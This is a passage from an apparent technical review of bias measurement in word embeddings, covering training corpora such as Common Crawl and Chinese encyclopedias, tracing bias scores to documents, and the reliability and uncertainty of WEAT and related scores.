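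The accuracy test also assumes that a method is more accurate when it shows a larger gap between conservative and liberal outlets. The true gap may be small, since newspapers express prejudice less openly than people answering questionnaires. BERT's training text also influences two of the methods, so they do not measure the articles alone.

### Two Chinese encyclopedias

Training text may matter more than the small difference between Wikipedia and Common Crawl in GloVe suggests. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, compared word2vec vectors that another team had trained in the same way on Chinese-language Wikipedia and Baidu Baike. The Chinese government has blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia in mainland China since 2015. Baidu Baike, which is not blocked, reviews every edit before publication and requires editors to register their real names. It had 16 million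 entries in 2019, about 16 times as many as Chinese-language Wikipedia, which makes it attractive as training text.

Yang and Roberts chose words for ten topics, including democracy, elections, surveillance and the Chinese Communist Party. They measured whether each word lay closer to positive or negative words, using first a list based on party propaganda (stability and prosperity against chaos and decline) and then a general sentiment dictionary. Their effect size compares the same words in two embeddings, whereas an ordinary WEAT compares two groups of words in one embedding. To make the embeddings comparable, they kept only their shared vocabulary and rescaled every dimension to the same mean and spread.

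Eighteen of the 20 comparisons went in the direction expected from censorship, and 14 of these had a p-value of 0.05 or less. Words about democracy were more negative in Baidu Baike, with effect sizes of −0.50 on the propaganda list and −0.56 on the dictionary. Words about the Communist Party were more positive, at 1.05 and 1.39. The People's Daily, the party's newspaper, differed from Wikipedia in much the same way. The main exception was dissidents, whose names were more negative in Baidu Baike on one list and more positive on the other. Yang and Roberts think Baidu Baike contains too little about them to give their names strong associations.

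They then trained classifiers with each embedding, on the same 2,642 news headlines, to label headlines as positive or negative. Accuracy was nearly the same, with Baidu Baike ahead by 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points, but the errors differed. With all three types of classifier, Baidu Baike's vectors led to more negative labels for headlines about freedom and collective action, and more positive ones for headlines about figures the party admires. For example, in one headline Taiwan's president hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy. One classifier labelled it negative with Baidu Baike's vectors and positive, as the human raters had, with Wikipedia's. There was no reliable difference for headlines about surveillance or social control.

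Yang and Roberts do not claim to have isolated the effect of censorship. The encyclopedias also differ in size and in who writes them, and censorship itself affects who becomes an editor. But because the training method was the same, the differences between the embeddings must come from the texts, apart from any randomness in training.

### Languages other than English

Audits in other languages mix differences in the text with problems of translation. Lauscher and Glavaš ran six WEAT tests on fastText vectors trained on Wikipedia in seven languages, and found a link between men and careers in all of them, with effect sizes from 1.59 in German to 1.87 in Russian. On science and the arts, the effect was 1.30 in English but only 0.05 in German, which they interpreted as a sign of less bias in German texts. Kurpicz-Briki (2020), in *Social stereotypes in pre-trained language models*, tested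 German and French embeddings using common Swiss first names. She found bias about gender and origin in both, but could not reproduce every English result. Rankwiler and Kurpicz-Briki (2024), in *Evaluating Labor Market Biases Reflected in German Word Embeddings*, give the German figures from that study, which used a fastText file trained on Common Crawl and Wikipedia. Translated lists gave non-significant effects of 0.23 for mathematics and 0.11 for science, but a list of the university subjects that Swiss men and women most often choose gave 1.74, so the German file does contain a link between subjects and gender that the translated lists miss. Embeddings also learn the grammatical gender of nouns, which can distort scores for social bias, as *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings of Gendered Languages* (2022) shows for five languages, including German and French. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño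 (2022), in *The (Undesired) Attenuation of Human Biases by Multilinguality*, controlled the other factors more tightly by training fastText on 1.7 billion words of Common Crawl in each of nine languages. They also asked native speakers to write their own lists for the harmless tests on flowers, insects, instruments and weapons. Lists from speakers of the same language gave widely different scores, and three of the five American English lists for flowers and insects gave results compatible with no association.

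## Common Crawl as a source of bias

In the audits, Common Crawl vectors tend to score somewhat higher for bias than vectors trained on Wikipedia and news with the same algorithm, but they do not reliably score highest. Speer suspected in 2017 that GloVe 42B had picked up its ethnic bias from the unsavoury websites in Common Crawl. No editor checks the web as editors check a newspaper or an encyclopedia, so its content could plausibly make embeddings more biased. But the vector files differ in too many other ways for anyone to attribute the gap to the text.

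Lauscher and Glavaš found GloVe slightly more biased when trained on Common Crawl than on Wikipedia. In the audit by Sesari and colleagues, the fastText crawl file was more biased than the wiki-news file on most measurements, but GloVe's crawl files were about as biased as GloVe 6B. LexVec ranked last of seven on two of WEFE's four scores and fifth on the other two. GloVe 6B, which contains no Common Crawl text, ranked last on both versions of WEAT. Google News vectors were more biased than GloVe 42B in Speer's own test. In Rozado's audit, the Common Crawl files mostly leaned the same way as the others.

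### How pages get into the archive

Common Crawl is a non-profit organisation that copies web pages and gives the copies away. Gil Elbaz founded it in 2007 after leaving Google, which he feared would monopolise innovation because of the data it held. Common Crawl says its archive now exceeds 10 petabytes and grows by about two billion pages with each roughly monthly crawl.

Common Crawl holds only a small part of the web. In *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, Baack (2024) interviewed the organisation's director and its main crawl engineer, who both rejected the popular description of the archive as a copy of the internet. The crawler takes only some pages from each site, and Facebook and other large social media platforms block it. Common Crawl deliberately does not filter the content, except to fight spam. The director explained that a researcher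 measuring how common hate speech is in a country would need the archive to include it.

The method of choosing pages has changed twice, as Nagel (2023), in *Common Crawl*, a set of slides from the organisation, explains. Until 2012 the crawler used PageRank, which rates a page by the importance of the pages that link to it. From 2013 to 2016 it mainly followed lists from the search engine blekko, which Common Crawl hoped would help it avoid spam and pornography. Since 2017 it has ranked web domains by harmonic centrality:

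$$H(x)=\sum_{y\neq x}\frac{1}{d(y,x)}$$

Each domain that can reach another through links adds 1/d to that domain's score, where d is the smallest number of links between them. A domain that three others link to directly, and that four more reach in two steps, scores 3 + 4/2 = 5. The crawler allows more addresses from domains with higher scores. In 2022 it could take up to 35 million from a top domain and only 1,000 from one at the bottom of the ranking. Spam can still get through, and in October 2017 a cluster of 70,000 linked spam domains supplied 1.5% of that month's crawl.

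These changes matter because the two best-known sets of Common Crawl embeddings were trained on crawls from different periods. Stanford NLP first released GloVe in August 2014, so its pages date from the PageRank years or the early blekko years. Facebook's fastText vectors use the May 2017 crawl, after the switch to harmonic centrality. "Common Crawl" in an audit's table can therefore refer to quite different collections of pages.

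### What the embedding makers filtered out

It is unclear how the GloVe team cleaned its web text. *A New Pair of GloVes* (Carlson, Bauer and Manning, 2025), Stanford's report on its newer vectors, acknowledges that the data versions and preprocessing for the 2014 models were not carefully documented.

The fastText team documented its data preparation better. *Advances in Pre-Training Distributed Word Representations* (Mikolov, Grave and colleagues, 2017) describes a simple program that kept English documents and discarded low-quality ones. It used a unigram language model, which judges a document by how common its individual words are and ignores their order. The team then deleted repeated sentences, leaving 630 billion words, and found that this significantly improved the vectors. They did no elaborate normalisation and mention no step aimed at hateful or sexual pages. The language-model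 filter should catch gibberish and foreign text, but a fluent racist essay in ordinary English would probably pass.

Repetition is a bigger problem in web text than in other sources. Grave, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Word Vectors for 157 Languages*, processed the same May 2017 crawl for other languages, keeping only lines of more than 100 characters whose language a classifier could identify with confidence. Deleting identical lines removed 37% of the crawl text, compared with 21% of Wikipedia. Without this step, a slogan in the footer of a large shopping site counts once for every page of the site, as do its word associations. Such repetition may have affected the 2014 GloVe vectors.

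Grave and colleagues combined the crawl with Wikipedia, but in most languages Wikipedia is a tiny part of the training text. German has 65.6 billion tokens from the crawl and 1.4 billion from Wikipedia, so the German fastText vectors that Kurpicz-Briki audited were trained on about 98% crawl text.

### Hateful, sexual and unrepresentative text

*What's in the Box?* (2021) is the best-known measurement of what the archive contains. Luccioni and Viviano took a random 1% of the files from the late 2020 crawl and filtered the pages by language, which left 5.8 million. They used three methods to detect hate speech: a list of terms, which flagged pages containing at least three of them; HateSonar, a classifier trained on web forums and Twitter; and DELIMIT, a version of BERT trained on social media. For sexual content they used only a list of terms.

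Luccioni and Viviano also tested a common way of cleaning web text, which uses a language model trained on good text, such as Wikipedia, to score each page by perplexity. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts the page, and high perplexity is treated as a sign of poor quality. They sorted the pages by perplexity into three equal groups.

| Share of pages flagged | Whole sample | Highest-quality third | Lowest-quality third |
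|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more hate terms | 6.38% | 6.19% | 8.26% |
| Hate speech, DELIMIT | 5.24% | 5.77% | 5.66% |
| Hate speech, HateSonar | 4.02% | 3.47% | 5.09% |
| Three or more sexual terms | 1.36% | 0.42% | 3.11% |

Keeping only the highest-quality third of pages would remove most of the sexual ones but barely reduce the share that are hateful, because prejudice is often expressed in well-formed sentences. The fastText filter was cruder, so it is unlikely to have done better.

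The three detectors found similar rates of hate speech but flagged different pages. The term list picked up slurs, HateSonar also found debates about racial supremacy, and many of DELIMIT's hits were pornographic pages describing violence against particular ethnic groups. The true rate is therefore uncertain. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) used a language model to classify three million pages sampled from Common Crawl and two filtered collections made from it. It rated 4.1% of the Common Crawl pages as toxic in any way, including 2.2% for sexual content and 0.82% for illegal activities. That total is lower than two of the three 2021 rates for hate speech alone. In C4, Google's filtered version of a single crawl, the toxic share was 2.11%.

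Filtering can also introduce new skews into a corpus. C4's makers deleted every page that contained a word from a public list of obscenities, and Baack notes that this also removed harmless pages from LGBTQ communities. An embedding trained on the filtered corpus would learn words for gay people from fewer pages written by gay people.

Luccioni and Viviano argue that the archive also over-represents young, English-speaking people in rich countries, because they use the internet most. They inferred this from figures on internet access and did not measure it. The slant towards English is better established. According to Nagel, 43% to 47% of the pages in each year from 2018 to 2022 were in English, partly because the crawler runs from Virginia and asks sites for their English version. But for an English embedding, the share of other languages matters less than who wrote the English pages, and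 nobody has good figures on that.

All of these measurements come from samples of recent crawls, so they do not describe the pages that went into GloVe in 2014 or fastText in 2017. The samples are small because searching the whole archive takes a lot of computing. In *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) made it practical to search a smaller collection in full. They indexed 1.5 terabytes of text in four languages from FineWeb-2, a filtered collection of web text, and most of their searches take milliseconds.

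### Tracing a bias score to documents

The estimate that about 5% of pages may be hateful doesn't measure how much those pages add to a WEAT score. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to measure such contributions for GloVe. It defines a document's contribution as the bias score of the embedding trained on the full text minus the score of one trained without that document.

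Deleting a document, retraining and scoring again would not show how much that document contributes to an embedding's bias. Training starts from random numbers, so two runs on identical text give slightly different scores, and this variation is larger than the effect of a typical article. Testing each of 1.4 million newspaper articles this way would also take 1.4 million training runs.

Brunet and colleagues estimate the effect instead. GloVe's table of co-occurrence counts, X, is the sum of smaller tables, one per document, so subtracting a document's table gives exactly the table that GloVe would have seen without it. The harder part is predicting how the vectors would respond. GloVe chooses them to minimise

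$$\sum_{i,j} f(X_{ij})\left(w_i\cdot u_j+b_i+c_j-\log X_{ij}\right)^2$$

where X<sub>ij</sub> records how often word j occurs near word i, w<sub>i</sub> is the vector of word i, u<sub>j</sub> is a second vector that describes word j as a neighbour, b<sub>i</sub> and c<sub>j</sub> are adjustable constants, and f gives more weight to pairs that occur together often. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate how the best solution to such a problem shifts when the data change a little. They normally require a matrix with one row and one column for every number the model has learned, which is about 86 million for the newspaper embedding.

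To avoid this, the researchers pretend that only the word vectors would move and that the neighbour vectors and constants would stay where they are. Each word's vector then depends only on its own row of the table, and the huge matrix breaks up into separate blocks of 200 by 200. The new vector of word i is approximately

$$\tilde w_i\approx w_i-H_i^{-1}\left[g_i(\tilde X)-g_i(X)\right],\qquad H_i=\sum_j 2f(X_{ij})\,u_ju_j^{\top}$$

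where X̃ is the table without the document. The term g<sub>i</sub> is the slope of the quantity being minimised as w<sub>i</sub> changes, and H<sub>i</sub> is its curvature. A rare word has small counts and therefore little curvature, so the same change in the data moves it further. WEAT uses only a few dozen words, so for each document the program updates just the test words that occur in it and recalculates the effect size.

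Brunet and colleagues tested word vectors trained on 29,344 Simple English Wikipedia articles and others trained on 1.4 million New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007 (976 million tokens). They measured how strongly the vectors associated science and the arts with men and women, and musical instruments and weapons with pleasant and unpleasant words. The gender association had an effect size of 0.96 in the Wikipedia vectors and 1.14 in the newspaper vectors.

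They then checked the predictions by retraining. They deleted groups of documents that the method identified as raising or lowering a score, trained five new embeddings without each group, and compared the average score with the prediction. The predictions accounted for at least 98.5% of the variation in the measured scores for both texts and both associations, though the method underestimated the change when a deletion was large enough to reverse the bias. Deleting 38 of the 40 groups it selected changed the score significantly, compared with two of 36 groups chosen at random, about as many as chance would produce.

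The table shows the actual change in the science and arts score in the Wikipedia vectors after the researchers deleted the documents that raised it most. The middle column shows the change when they chose the documents by a simpler method, based only on how often words occur together relative to chance. A fall of more than 100% means the association reversed.

| Documents deleted | Chosen from co-occurrence counts | Chosen by the approximation |
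|---|---|---|
| 10 | −4% | −40% |
| 30 | −23% | −57% |
| 100 | −50% | −147% |
| 300 | −67% | −187% |

Deleting 1,000 New York Times articles, or 0.07% of the total, reversed the link between men and science. Deleting the 10,000 most influential articles also nearly removed the association from word2vec vectors trained on the same newspaper, reducing the effect size from 1.35 to 0.11. Accuracy on analogies did not change noticeably in either case.

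On this evidence, a few per cent of hateful pages could easily shift a score, but the influential newspaper articles were not hateful. Those that strengthened the link between men and science included obituaries of male astronomers and a list of new members of the Academy of Sciences, almost all men. Articles that weakened it included one about the obstacles women face in astronomy and several reports on hormone therapy. Accurate reporting can produce a strong gender score, so removing hate speech from Common Crawl would not necessarily lower its score on this test. Brunet and colleagues did not test race, for which the results might be different.

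The 0.07% figure also depends heavily on WEAT itself. Many of the most influential articles were about astronomy or contained "hers", and "astronomy" and "hers" are the rarest words in their WEAT lists. The deletions moved rarer test words further relative to the others, so a handful of articles can change the whole average by moving one or two rare words. Brunet and colleagues present this as a weakness of the test.

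### Obstacles to tracing bias in the released files

No one seems to have published an attempt to trace the bias of GloVe 840B, or of any other large Common Crawl embedding, to the web pages it was trained on. Part of the reason is computing power. Brunet and colleagues trained some 400 embeddings to check their method on two much smaller texts, and GloVe 840B was trained on 840 billion tokens, about 860 times as many as the New York Times articles contain.

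The method also cannot be applied to the released GloVe vectors. It needs a table for each document, which nobody can rebuild without a record of which pages the GloVe team used and how it cleaned them. The approximation uses the neighbour vectors and constants from training, but a downloaded GloVe file contains only one vector per word. A researcher would therefore have to train a new embedding on a known part of Common Crawl, and the results would describe that embedding rather than the released one.

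The approximation holds only when the deleted part of the text is small, so it might fail if all the pages that DELIMIT flags, about one in twenty, were deleted. *A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings* (2021) instead uses the same approximation to lower the influence of biased documents during training, without deleting any text.

### Size, vocabulary and capital letters

Without a way to trace bias to particular pages, the claim about Common Crawl depends on comparing finished embedding files, which differ in more than their source. Sesari and colleagues scored bias on careers and families at 0.74 for GloVe 42B and 1.27 for GloVe 840B, although both were trained on Common Crawl with the same algorithm and number of dimensions. GloVe 6B, trained on Wikipedia and newswire, scored 1.32. The gap between the two Common Crawl files is about ten times the gap between GloVe 840B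 and GloVe 6B.

The files differ most obviously in the amount of text they were trained on. GloVe 840B was trained on 140 times as many tokens as GloVe 6B, and the fastText crawl file on about 40 times as many as the wiki-news file. An association can go undetected when there is too little text, as in the Arabic experiments of Lauscher and colleagues. The first names in the race tests are mostly uncommon, so a web-trained file may score higher on those tests simply because its text contains the names often enough.

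An embedding's vocabulary limits which words a bias test can use. GloVe 6B covers 400,000 words and GloVe 42B covers 1.9 million. If a name is missing from one file, an auditor has to drop it there, and so tests the two files on slightly different word lists.

Capitalization could also affect the careers test, because "Bill" is one of its eight male names and only GloVe 840B distinguishes the name from the ordinary word. But capitalization cannot explain the whole gap between the two web files, because GloVe 6B is also lowercase and scores about as high as GloVe 840B.

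The training text for fastText's wiki-news vectors also includes some unedited prose. Mikolov and colleagues used a Wikipedia archive that contains discussion pages as well as articles, and they added a general web corpus. An audit that compares these vectors with fastText's Common Crawl vectors is therefore comparing a lot of web text with a smaller mixture that also includes some web text.

### The 2024 GloVe vectors

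Carlson and colleagues trained Stanford's two newer sets of GloVe vectors largely because the old ones had no entries for words such as "covid". One set uses Wikipedia as of July 2024 and the Gigaword newswire collection. Wikipedia had roughly doubled in size since 2014, so they included Gigaword twice to keep the balance, and Gigaword makes up about 74% of the text. The other set uses text from four parts of Dolma.

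| Part of the Dolma text | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 87.2 billion | 40% |
| Reddit | 68.9 billion | 32% |
| C4 | 60 billion | 27% |
| Project Gutenberg books | 2.3 billion | 1% |

C4 also comes from Common Crawl, so two thirds of this text is web crawl, part of it heavily filtered. Most of the rest is from Reddit, so the new file is a poor substitute for GloVe 840B.

Carlson and colleagues compared the new vectors with the 2014 ones on analogies, word similarity and recognising names, but not on bias. The new vectors were better at recognising names in recent articles and worse on word similarity. For the Dolma vectors, the ten largest disagreements with human ratings on one test were all pairs of opposites, such as "agree" and "argue", that the vectors placed too close together. This could affect a bias audit, because if the vectors hardly separate pleasant words from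 unpleasant ones, the raw WEAT difference will be small whatever the text contains.

The two new sets would allow a cleaner test of the claim about Common Crawl than the 2014 files do. Both are lowercase, have 300-dimensional versions and cover 1.2 to 1.3 million words. The team trained both with the same tokenizer, a ten-word window and almost identical settings. Their training corpora still differ in size (220 billion tokens and 11.9 billion), and a higher score for the Dolma vectors could come from Reddit as easily as from Common Crawl. Training GloVe separately on equal amounts of each Dolma source would remove both problems.

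## How scores change with the word lists and with retraining

Training GloVe on equal amounts of Common Crawl and Reddit text would make the comparison between them fairer, but the bias scores would still depend on the words in the test and on the random initialization. Several studies have measured how much such details matter by changing one and recalculating the scores.

### Replacing "he" and "she" with "man" and "woman"

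Measuring gender bias requires words that represent men and women, and "man" and "woman" should work as well as "he" and "she". Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) tested this in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, using the Google News embeddings, 320 occupations and each of Bolukbasi and colleagues' ten gender pairs separately. With a single pair, a word's Direct Bias is the same as its WEAT association, which is its cosine with one gender word minus its cosine with the other. They also tested relational inner product association (RIPA), which does not rescale the word's vector to length 1, and the neighbourhood bias metric (NBM), which compares how many of a word's 100 nearest neighbours lean male and how many lean female.

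The table gives agreement on whether an occupation leans male or female, measured by kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Score | Agreement between the ten pairs | Changes of pair that moved a score by over one standard deviation | Agreement after capitalising the pair | Agreement between singular and plural occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Bias / WEAT association | 0.45 | 69% | 0.42 | 0.46 |
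| RIPA | 0.42 | 66% | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| NBM | 0.29 | 71% | 0.39 | 0.56 |

"Surgeon" leans male under RIPA with the pair "he" and "she", but female with "man" and "woman". Under the WEAT association with "he" and "she", "surgeon" leans male and "surgeons" leans female. Only about a quarter of occupations leaned the same way with all ten word pairs under Direct Bias and RIPA, and fewer than 15% did under NBM. Some reversals matter little, because a word with almost no lean can change direction after a tiny change in score. But most changes of pair also moved the score by more than one standard deviation, which Zhang and colleagues calculated from about 48,000 common words.

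Much of the disagreement arises because different word pairs give different directions. Subtracting "he" from "she" gives one direction, and subtracting "man" from "woman" gives another. The ten directions have an average cosine of 0.5 with one another, or an angle of 60 degrees. A randomly placed word would fall on opposite sides of two such directions one time in three, for a kappa of about 0.33. The kappa for the occupations, 0.45, is not much higher. When Zhang and colleagues kept the pair fixed and changed the formula from Direct Bias to RIPA, agreement was 0.83, so the pair mattered much more than the formula.

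They also tested the scores on words with a known or stereotypical gender. For 26 animal names such as "hen" and "rooster", average agreement with the correct gender (kappa) was 0.42 for Direct Bias, 0.35 for RIPA and 0.15 for NBM. For 58 words based on a 1974 psychological inventory of stereotypically male and female traits, such as "assertive" and "compassionate", it was at most 0.19 for all three scores. Some of the errors on traits may reflect changes in stereotypes since 1974, but that can't explain the errors on animals.

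Zhang and colleagues also dispute the analogy that made the subject famous, "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker". "Man" and "woman" have a cosine of 0.77 in the Google News file, so subtracting one and adding the other changes the vector for "computer programmer" only slightly. The answer to such an analogy is usually a word similar to the second term. For example, "man is to apple as woman is to" gives "apples". "Computer programmer" and "homemaker" have a cosine of 0.50, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the analogy to this similarity. That explains why the answer is close to "computer programmer", but not why it is "homemaker" rather than another nearby word, so the objection weakens the evidence from analogies but does not refute it.

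### Where the word lists come from

WEAT uses lists instead of a single pair, which should average out some of this variation, but the result then depends on how researchers compiled the lists. *Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) examined 178 lists from 18 highly cited papers. Seven papers reused lists from earlier bias research, seven extracted words from a text, and six borrowed them from psychology or other social sciences. Fewer relied on the researchers' own choices, dictionaries, crowd workers or population records, and several combined sources. The reasons for a choice were often unclear, and in one case Antoniak and Mimno could not find the full list. Because many papers share lists, two audits that agree may be repeating the same measurement.

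Some word lists already contain a stereotype. A list for ugliness includes "fat" and "wrinkled", and a list for domestic work includes "mom", which ties the topic to women before any bias is measured. A list of unpleasant words includes "jail", "poverty" and "cancer", which texts may mention more often alongside some groups for reasons other than dislike.

To test how much the choice of word list matters, Antoniak and Mimno trained skip-gram vectors on New York Times articles, Wikipedia articles and two genres of Goodreads book reviews, using 20 resampled copies of each text. They measured how close six published lists of women's words lay to unpleasant words. The lists gave consistent results for reviews of romances but very different results for reviews of history and biography, so a researcher comparing the genres could reach opposite conclusions with different lists. Results varied similarly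 in the Google News file. However, the lists do not all represent the same concept, since one contains ordinary words such as "sister" and "girl" and another contains occupations such as "nanny" and "baker".

Two lists can also be too similar. Antoniak and Mimno ranked the vocabulary along the direction between two lists and took the difference between the lists' average ranks, scaled from 0 to 1. Career and family words scored 0.933 in the Wikipedia vectors. Surnames meant to represent Black and white Americans scored 0.050, because census data hardly separate the two groups and names such as "Harris" and "Robinson" are on both lists. These surnames appear to come from Garg and colleagues, whose surnames WEFE also uses in its ethnicity queries. Any WEFE query that compared these two lists would mostly measure noise.

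The order of the words also matters for scores that use matched pairs, such as Direct Bias. When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the gender pairs, so that "he" might be matched with "mother", the dominant gender direction disappeared. But shuffling a set of social class pairs, such as "richest" and "poorest", produced a direction that explained more of the variation than the intended pairs did.

### Training the same embedding 32 times

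Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, studied how both retraining and word choice affect bias scores. They trained skip-gram word2vec and GloVe 32 times each on Wikipedia articles and on two Reddit forums, r/AskScience and r/AskHistorians. Within each set of 32, they changed only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. They then tested the bias measures for three kinds of reliability that psychologists use to judge questionnaires.

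| Kind of reliability | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | The random seed | Acceptable for most words and gender pairs |
| Inter-rater consistency | The formula (Direct Bias, RIPA or NBM) | Low for most words and gender pairs |
| Internal consistency | The words within a list, or the gender pairs | Acceptable for most lists, but it depends on the text |

Retraining changed the scores least. Most words had a reliability above 0.6, where 1 means that the random seed makes no difference. Rare words were less reliable. In the skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia, 0.1% of the full vocabulary fell below 0.5, compared with 0.01% of the 10,000 most common words. Both shares are small, but bias tests on race depend on uncommon first names, and Du and colleagues advise checking the reliability of infrequent words before using them.

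Across words, the formulas' scores correlate at between 0.84 and 0.92, so they order words in much the same way. Consistency between the formulas is low because Du and colleagues' consistency score measures whether they agree on which gender pairs give an individual word a strong bias, and they mostly do not.

How consistently the words in a list score depends on the training text. WEAT's eight mathematics words had gender scores similar to one another in the r/AskScience vectors but not in the r/AskHistorians vectors, where consistency also varied greatly with the algorithm and formula. An audit that applies one list to vectors trained on news, tweets and web pages may therefore measure a coherent topic in one set of vectors and a loose collection of words in another.

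The choice among the three formulas explained only 0.4% of the variation in test-retest reliability, so none was clearly more stable under retraining. The algorithm explained 18% of that variation and 43% of the variation in consistency between formulas, while the training text explained 1% and 3%. Du and colleagues do not name a better algorithm because they used default settings, which gave GloVe a context window of 15 words and skip-gram a window of 5. They found that singular pairs such as "boy" and "girl" were more reliable than plural pairs such as "boys" and "girls".

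### Testing a score before using it

A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing. Bommasani and Liang (2022), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, propose eight tests that a bias score should pass before anyone relies on it. Six concern validity, or whether the score captures social bias, and two concern reliability. For their own word-embedding score, they take the cosine between the average vector of a concept's words and the average vector of each group's words. They then convert these cosines into shares that add up to 1 and measure how far the shares are from a stated reference, such as equal shares for all groups.

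One of the validity tests compares gender scores for 104 occupations with American employment data. The table gives rank correlations for two versions of the test. The historical version uses vectors trained on text from each decade of the twentieth century, and the recent version compares modern word2vec vectors with 2010 census data.

| Score | Historical | Recent |
|---|---|---|
| Bommasani and Liang | 0.83 | 0.42 |
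| Cosine score of Garg and colleagues | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| WEAT association | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Straight-line distance score of Garg and colleagues, the basis of RND | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Direct Bias | 0.26 | 0.05 |

Scores that average over words did better than those that extract a single direction from the differences between paired words, such as Direct Bias. Bommasani and Liang's score has the highest historical correlation but ranks below three older scores on the recent data. The historical correlations cover only about ten decades, too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.71 from one of 0.83.

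The results are also relevant to rankings that include debiased files. Bommasani and Liang tested eight combinations of embedding, debiasing method and social group. Every method lowered the score its designers had targeted, but Bommasani and Liang's own bias score did not fall in seven of the eight cases.

To test reliability, they cut the word lists for each group to three or five words and repeated the measurement. The results correlated with those from the full lists at between 0.88 and 0.92 for word2vec and GloVe. These results are much steadier than Zhang and colleagues' results for single pairs, which suggests that using even a few words per group removes most of the instability in how a file ranks occupations.

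### Putting an interval on a WEAT score

WEAT computes its p-value by reshuffling only the target words that the researchers chose, so, as Antoniak and Mimno point out, the p-value does not account for words outside the lists.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, make the stronger claim that WEAT detects bias where none exists. They simulated tests with eight words in each of the four lists, drew every cosine at random from the same distribution, and reported that about 38% of samples had an effect size at least as extreme as their example of 1.27. That figure does not fit the simulation they describe. With no bias and 16 interchangeable target words, an effect size of 1.27 corresponds to a t-statistic of about 3.2, and one at least that large in either direction should occur in fewer than 1% of samples.

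Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak's other argument, that WEAT hides how much individual cosines vary because it averages them for each word before calculating the spread, is sounder. They modelled every cosine distance between a group word and an attribute word, and added neutral words and ordinary words about people for comparison. In the Google News and GloVe files, words from stereotypes about a religious or racial group were not systematically closer to that group than words from stereotypes about other groups. The intervals were wide, and they recommend longer lists. Their method may be too cautious, because it found only small differences from neutral words even for flowers and insects, one of WEAT's clearest results.

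For GloVe, Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings*, calculate how precisely the training text determines each vector. Their method, GloVe-V, uses the same simplification as Brunet and colleagues, holding the neighbour vectors u<sub>j</sub> and the constants fixed. Fitting one word's vector then becomes an ordinary weighted regression, and the uncertainty of the vector w<sub>i</sub> is

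$$\Sigma_i=\sigma_i^2\Big(\sum_j f(X_{ij})\,u_ju_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

where the sum covers the words that occur near word i, and σ<sub>i</sub>² measures how badly the fitted vector reproduces the word's co-occurrence counts. A rare word has few counts, so the sum is small and the uncertainty large. Researchers can draw many plausible vectors from this distribution, recalculate the WEAT score each time, and use the spread as an interval.

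Vallebueno and colleagues applied the method to GloVe vectors trained on twentieth-century American texts. Of three WEAT gender tests, the one for careers and families had the largest effect size. It was significantly larger than the effect for mathematics and the arts (p < 0.001) but not the effect for science and the arts (p = 0.11), a distinction that a ranking would not show. They also found that the association between Asian surnames and words for outsiders was stronger for common surnames than for the full list. The most common names included those of historical figures such as Mao, so dropping rare names, as researchers often do, exaggerated the bias.

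GloVe-V cannot provide intervals for the downloadable GloVe files because it needs the co-occurrence table, which Stanford NLP did not release with them. It does not work for word2vec or fastText. It covers only words that occur near more distinct words than the vector has dimensions, which was 36% of the vocabulary in 300-dimensional vectors trained on a New York Times corpus. Vallebueno and colleagues note that the intervals do not account for the effects of different documents and training settings.

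### What an interval on a model's rank would require

For someone choosing an embedding file to download, the main uncertainty about a file's rank comes from the choice of words in the lists. An auditor could estimate this effect without retraining any embeddings by resampling each list with replacement to its original length, scoring every file on the new lists, and ranking the files again. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 95% of a file's ranks would form an interval. If Numberbatch came first in 550 rounds and second in 450, the data would not support calling it the least biased. WEAT and RND are quick to recalculate, but RNSB would need a new classifier for each file and round.

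Audits of newer systems already resample in this way. *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, resampled its images or statements 1,000 times to get 95% intervals. It also shuffled the male and female labels to estimate how much bias would appear by chance.

Each round must use the same resampled words for all the files, because a word with an extreme score in one file often has one in the others. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026), an audit of embedding models for recruitment, compares models in pairs on the same 28 professions for this reason. It also warns against counting every pair of texts as a separate observation, since each biography appears in thousands of pairs. The same applies to WEAT, where 16 target words and 16 attribute words give 256 cosines but far fewer than 256 independent observations.

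Claims about algorithms or training texts need a different interval, one that covers variation between training runs. A released embedding file always gives the same score on the same words, but Du and colleagues note that it has "fixed randomness" because its makers trained it once with one seed. To find out whether an algorithm such as GloVe or a text such as Common Crawl generally produces more bias than the alternatives, a researcher would have to train each combination of algorithm and text several times, with different seeds and resampled documents, then score and rank the results from each round.

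WEFE's seven embedding files and the 15 of Sesari and colleagues each come from a single training run, so the audits cannot separate real differences between algorithms and texts from chance variation between runs. Adding more files would not help, because each would bring another algorithm, text or vector length instead of a repeat. Neither audit measured the chance variation, but if it gave each of WEFE's overall WEAT scores a standard deviation of 0.05, the difference between two files' scores would have a standard deviation of 0.07, as large as the gap between Numberbatch (0.61) and fastText (0.68).

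Repeated training is practical only on smaller texts. *Artificial mental phenomena* (2019) describes training 32 GloVe models on resampled copies of Wikipedia. The corpus was too large to resample in memory, so the program read it line by line and included each line a random number of times, averaging one. Du and colleagues used about 500 hours of processor time to train their embeddings. GloVe 840B's training text is over 5,000 times as large as their r/AskScience corpus.

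### How far longer lists and pooled queries help

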